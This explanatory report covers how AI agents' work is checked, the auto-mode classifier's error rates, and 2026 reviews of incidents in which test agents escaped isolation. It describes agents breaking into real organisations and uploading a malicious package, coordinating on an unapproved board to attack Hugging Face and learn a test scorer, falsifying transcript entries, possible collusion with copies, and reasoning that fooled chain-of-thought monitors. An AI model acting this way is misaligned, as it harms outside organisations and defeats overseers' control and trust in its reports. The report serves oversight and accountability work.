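| | Fresh copy of the agent's model | Another developer's model | A person in the company | An outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, if people do the review |
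| Separate context | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they didn't supervise the run | Yes |
| Own evidence | If the company grants access | If the company grants access | Usually | Whatever a contract or the law secures |
| Different incentives | No | Partly | Depends on whom they report to | Mostly, though a paying client has influence |
| Power to stop | If the harness allows it | If the harness allows it | Yes, while on duty | Rarely in time |
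| Suitable volume | Every action | Every action | A few cases a day | A few runs a quarter |

A fresh copy of the agent is the easiest checker to set up, but it is also the most likely to make the same errors as the agent. Models might also cooperate with copies of themselves, which would make a copy a worse checker than its performance in tests suggests.

A model from another developer is probably the best default for reviewing large numbers of logs, even though its errors will overlap with the agent's. The company should choose the model by testing candidates on problems that the agent's self-review missed, because leaderboards don't show that overlap.

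Human reviewers have different training from an AI system and know things that never reach a log, such as what the customer-support team meant by "asked to leave", but they can be inattentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command or change a file. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but such a high rate suggests that many people click without reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A company therefore gets more out of human reviewers by asking them a few substantial questions.

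An outside body is the only one of the four that can credibly check the company's choices, such as which logs it kept and which alerts it ignored. But it is slow and expensive, and it usually gets involved after the harm has happened.

### When each check runs

A check before an action can prevent harm, but has to decide within seconds and can't know what the agent will do next. A later check can use the whole log but can't bring back erased data. A company therefore needs both, and should put the checks that run beforehand on actions that it can't reverse. For the nightly job, the arrangement might look like this:

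| Check | When it runs | What it covers | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as the block on accounts under a legal hold | Before each change | Everything | The agent, with the reason for the refusal |
| A separate model | Before each batch of deletions or invoices | All irreversible actions | The agent, then the engineer on call after repeated refusals |
| Comparison of the harness's log with the database and mail logs | After each stage | Everything | The engineer on call |
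| Self-review | 6 a.m. | The whole night | The team that owns the instruction |
| Review by another developer's model | Before staff read the report at 8 a.m. | The whole night | Internal audit |
| Human review | The same day | All flagged nights and a random 5% of the others | Internal audit and the team concerned |
| Outside review | Every quarter | Nights that the outside firm chooses | The board |

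The agent and the second model should each review the work without seeing the other's verdict first. In the self-report experiments described earlier, agents and outside monitors caught different cases, and the company would lose some of the benefit of using both if the second checker started from the first one's conclusions.

Random sampling works for faults that recur. If a fault happens on 20 nights and people read a random 5% of nights, the chance that they read at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it happens only once, the chance that they read that night is 5%. Sampling is still worthwhile because people can only find out what the checkers miss by reading nights that no checker flagged.

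AI developers use a similar arrangement to watch the agents that work inside their own companies. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI monitors read transcripts after the actions have taken place and flag suspicious ones. People then review the flagged transcripts and decide how to respond. A harmful action can slip through at any step, so the chance of catching it is

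share of transcripts monitored × share flagged × share that reaches a person × share that the person escalates

If the four steps had hypothetical success rates of 90%, 80%, 90% and 90%, only 58% of harmful actions would lead to a response, although no single step looks bad. GovAI criticises Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies known to have published information on such monitoring, for reporting too little of this chain. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag made-up attacks, but not how often those attacks get past later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI also asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. That delay matters for the nightly job, where an alert at 6 a.m. is too late to stop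 an invoice sent at 4 a.m.

### A thousand false alarms for eight real ones

Harmful actions are rare, so even a good checker can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the checker catches 80% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It would flag 8 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.80 = 8
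- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000

Only one alert in 126 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take a person 84 hours, and after the first hundred false alarms that person may well start to dismiss alerts without reading them. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add just two real alerts, so lowering the false alarm rate matters far more.

A second stage that re-examines only the alerts can do this. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. About 7 true alerts and 50 false ones remain, so one in eight is real, and the person needs less than five hours to review them. But the system now misses 2.8 harmful actions on average, up from 2.

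If either checker can raise an alert alone, a problem gets through only when both miss it, but the false alarms of both add up. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but a problem then gets through if either checker misses it. Under this rule, the two checkers from the start of this section, with miss rates of 30% and 20%, would together miss 44% of problems if their errors were independent. Correlation would lower this to 35% at r = 0.5, because more of their misses would fall on the same problems.

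A company can use both arrangements in turn. Either self-review or the second checker can raise an alert, and a slower, more careful stage sorts the alerts before anyone wakes an engineer.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for a system that works this way. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, a classifier decides whether the agent may carry out an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which the agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check. Riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to the classifier, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model with its own prompt.

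The classifier's first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to block if in doubt. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, ordinary work | Misses, real overreach | Misses, artificial leaks |
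|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the example of 100,000 actions with 10 harmful ones, the first stage alone would raise about 8,500 false alerts and 9 true ones. Both stages together would raise 400 false alerts and 8 true ones. The second stage is hardly independent, since it uses the same model and almost the same prompt. It can still remove most false alerts because many of them come from the first stage's instruction to block when in doubt.

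The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The classifier has a separate context and the power to stop an action, but its training is similar to the agent's. Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Including the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Without them, though, it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a database from one the agent made up.

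A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. If no user is present, as in the nightly job, the original design ends the run.

Other tests gave very different miss rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 constructed scenarios, in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 20% of the harmless ones. Some of the harmful actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions. But a company shouldn't assume that Anthropic's rates apply to its own agent without testing it on its own tasks.

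Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with artificial cases and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Facts from the surrounding system seem to help a checker, even though the agent's own account makes it worse.

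Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). As the testers tired of the requests, they refused fewer dangerous commands, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

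The published counts are enough to calculate a joint miss rate. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and people refused only 6 of those, so both missed 110, or 10.4%. If their misses had been independent, the joint rate would have been 9.5%, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.09. People missed so many commands that the correlation couldn't have exceeded 0.14, so the low value isn't reassuring. Adding a person to the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

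These testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the nightly job, that could mean sending one request a night, listing the accounts the agent is about to erase, to someone who is awake and has time to read it.

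## What have reviews of real agent logs found?

Anthropic could calculate auto mode's miss rates because its staff already knew which test actions were dangerous. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to search old agent logs without knowing how many incidents the logs contained.

The searches followed an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and accessed Hugging Face's live systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar.

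### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have had no connection. The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day the search began, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published the findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

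The search covered 141,006 runs, and the incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. A random 5% sample, like the one suggested for the nightly job, would have had a 26% chance of including at least one of the six.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Finding the conflict required comparing Anthropic's prompt with Irregular's test environment, and nobody did so until the review, although the earliest run dated from April. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring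 the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### The case that the first search missed

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it because the company, in a hurry to publish, had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. The agents overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access.

Anthropic noticed the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the incidents. Preparing for the outside review therefore helped uncover a case before METR had received those transcripts. Anthropic had described the 141,006 runs in its July figure as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but there were others it hadn't searched.

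| Model | Runs | What the model did | Incident identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a real company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | July |
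| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | August |

After finding the January case, Anthropic searched far more widely, through about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that attacks its models to find weaknesses, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and the logs of agents working for other agents. The scan had two stages:

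1. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. One person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each. A minute would almost certainly be too short for any of the seven runs behind the four incidents, which each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

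Finding four known incidents is weak evidence about how many unknown ones the scan missed. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four were also similar because they all came from the same partner's tests, so a scan that caught one was likely to catch the rest. An incident of a different kind, or one whose transcript contained no recognisable address, could have been harder to find.

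### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It wrote that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise, basing this on what Claude had said in its chain of thought. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

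Anthropic reached its new view by analysing the models' chains of thought more thoroughly and by experimenting on the logs. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence it could see, and checked whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was not a simulation, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

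They also showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. Without the history of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a result came from a real system. This supports reviewing a log in a fresh context, although single results are much easier to judge than a whole log.

Asking Mythos 5 about its actions afterwards was less useful because its answers were inconsistent. It sometimes said that its actions might have had real consequences, and it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it may have been less sure than it claimed.

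The experiments also made one result look less encouraging. In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped when it recognised a real target. When the researchers restarted that run, the model carried on attacking in most of the new versions. It may have stopped in the original run by chance, and even a careful reading of that one log would not have revealed this.

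Opus 4.7 instead identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as within the scope of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real systems, because it measured them in a simulation.

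Biased reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested new AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either, since auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, would have blocked only two of the three incidents from the July disclosure. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but it already knew about these incidents when it ran the test.

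### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack while its own investigation was still under way, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

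The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from each other. But about 1,200 of them communicated on an unapproved message board, and around 700 went on to take part in the attack.

Many of these agents had been trying to pass tasks that OpenAI didn't know were impossible. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Stealing the answers seems to have been less important. Both the transcripts and the message board helped establish this, since a single transcript contains one agent's reasons for joining in, while the board records how hundreds of agents divided up the work.

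About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. This is another reason to keep a second record outside the agent's control.

### What the investigators could not check

To read all the transcripts in six days, the three investigators would each have had to finish about 72 a day, and every transcript was extremely long. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". One AI classifier had particular trouble telling two categories of message apart, so the investigators combined them in their results. Combining the categories was a reasonable way to deal with a known weakness, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody noticed.

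The human investigators also made mistakes. They mistook a term that kept appearing in the messages for a phase of one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to clarify how it had put the data together and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts, after the team had pointed out gaps.

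OpenAI also supplied the data and limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the material the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, and it lacked a small part of the agents' activity. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, the same day as the outside report. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not confirm its claims.

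OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report other than the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed at most 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. That statement is useful, but readers cannot check it.

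### OpenAI's search of its own records

OpenAI has since started a much larger review on its own. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes of training and testing records. The search uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. After a broad search, three rounds of AI review narrow the results, and then people investigate each remaining case.

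By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It notifies an organisation when a model bypassed its security controls without permission or affected the availability of its services, and it prefers to notify when in doubt. The total can therefore include cases that weren't break-ins, and OpenAI says a notification doesn't mean that anyone's private information was accessed. After a month, the review had found no other compromise on the scale of the Hugging Face one, but the company expected to find more cases.

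Four of the organisations were Australian government bodies. OpenAI's agents had accessed their websites without authorisation in June, in one case while researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The review found this in mid-August, and OpenAI notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September, about three months after the agents visited the sites.

The review also showed that privacy can conflict with accountability. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that agents had copied 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. OpenAI had anonymised the images before using them in training, so it could not identify or notify the users. A company that removes names from its logs may have the same problem after an incident.

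### What outsiders found without access

Some of the agents' activity left traces on public websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

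The agents had used the wiki in May. According to The Next Web, no automated monitoring caught this, and OpenAI's officials had known about it for weeks before the researchers published. Other independent researchers then traced the agents to more sites. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to one of these sites, a chemistry wiki built by a school teacher.

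These researchers didn't need OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI couldn't redact what they published. But they could see only what the agents had left in public. They had no access to the agents' reasoning or instructions, and an agent that only read a page might leave nothing for an outsider to find.

Outsiders can also find problems by running their own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. During the institute's testing, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. In this case, the model had internet access by design.

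### What each review found, missed and cost

| Review | Material | Found | Missed or left out | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 141,006 runs | Three incidents | The January incident | Two days to find the incidents |
| Anthropic's wider scan | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents, and no others as severe | Unknown | AI review of 9.2 million transcripts |
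| OpenAI's record review | About 50 petabytes | Activity that led to more than 100 notifications | Unknown, with the review unfinished | Over $500,000 a day |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | How the agents coordinated and why they attacked | Anything outside the agreed scope, and some activity missing from the data | Six days on site and roughly $400,000 of credit |
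| Researchers without access | Public websites and edit histories | The wiki incident and activity on further sites | The agents' reasoning, and activity without public traces | The researchers' own time |

METR and Redwood Research used less computing credit in their whole investigation than OpenAI's record review uses in a day. The two reviews had different jobs, so the outside one isn't a cheaper substitute. The outside team examined a known attack and could concentrate on the agents involved, while OpenAI has to look for unknown incidents among mostly harmless records. Probably only a developer can afford such a search. An outside team is more useful for testing the developer's explanation of the findings.

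All of these reviews were slow. Anthropic found the January incident in August, about seven months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could carry out the wider scan, and that despite this effort the discovery came long after the event.

Live monitoring is much faster when it works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the July attack through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system. A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training had reached the internet through a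 configuration error, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later.

But monitors can miss things, as they did with the agents' work on the wiki, so a company still needs to search its logs later. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would not have guaranteed that a log from January still existed in August.

### Is access on the company's terms independent?

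METR believes that the investigation at OpenAI set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI invited the team early, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data on request. METR wants companies to keep inviting outsiders, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from allowing such investigations. It acknowledges that this influenced some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

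This is a conflict of interest even though no money changed hands. An investigator who depends on an invitation has a reason to be considerate to the host, because the host can decline to invite them again. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less to lose by criticizing the host.

Other critics want the public to see the records. US Representative Casar told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter of 2 September that the company's answers about the July incidents were insufficient because it had not released the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Releasing everything would be difficult because the logs may contain working attacks and other organisations' data. Anthropic faced this problem in July and promised to release only one lightly redacted transcript, which it published with its September assessment.

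METR and Casar are partly arguing about different things. METR is mainly defending the access it received, while Casar is asking for evidence the public can check. An investigator can have very wide access and still be unable to publish much of the evidence.

METR's later work at Anthropic tested the same kind of arrangement, though it wasn't a review of agent logs. From mid-August to late October, METR examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and it published its conclusions on 5 November. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and had "unprecedented access to internal data", which let it compare Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

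But Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi regretted that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow progress.

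Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. METR did disagree with Anthropic, but readers can't check whether the evidence supports its view.

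A separate review by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that they had not verified the fixes.

A company could give outsiders more independence without publishing its logs, for instance by letting them choose which records to examine and agreeing beforehand on narrow grounds for redaction. The agreement Anthropic signed with METR for the investigation of its own four incidents goes some way towards this. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*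 makes clear that the November report was a separate project. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early November.

### Who promises or requires outside checks

The main promises to admit outside evaluators date from September 2026. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable choice. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators. Altman supported giving evaluators the same access as employees, and the news agency ANI reported that he pledged OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Both commitments are voluntary. McCandlish wrote that METR's November report was separate from this scheme, so the report doesn't show that the scheme has begun.

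As NDTV notes, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents. In September, OpenAI asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls, and on 16 September it announced its own principles for disclosing such behaviour. But The Next Web points out that a duty to report begins only when a company knows about an incident. Anthropic did not know about the January break-in until it searched the right transcripts, and a company that never searched would not have known to report it.
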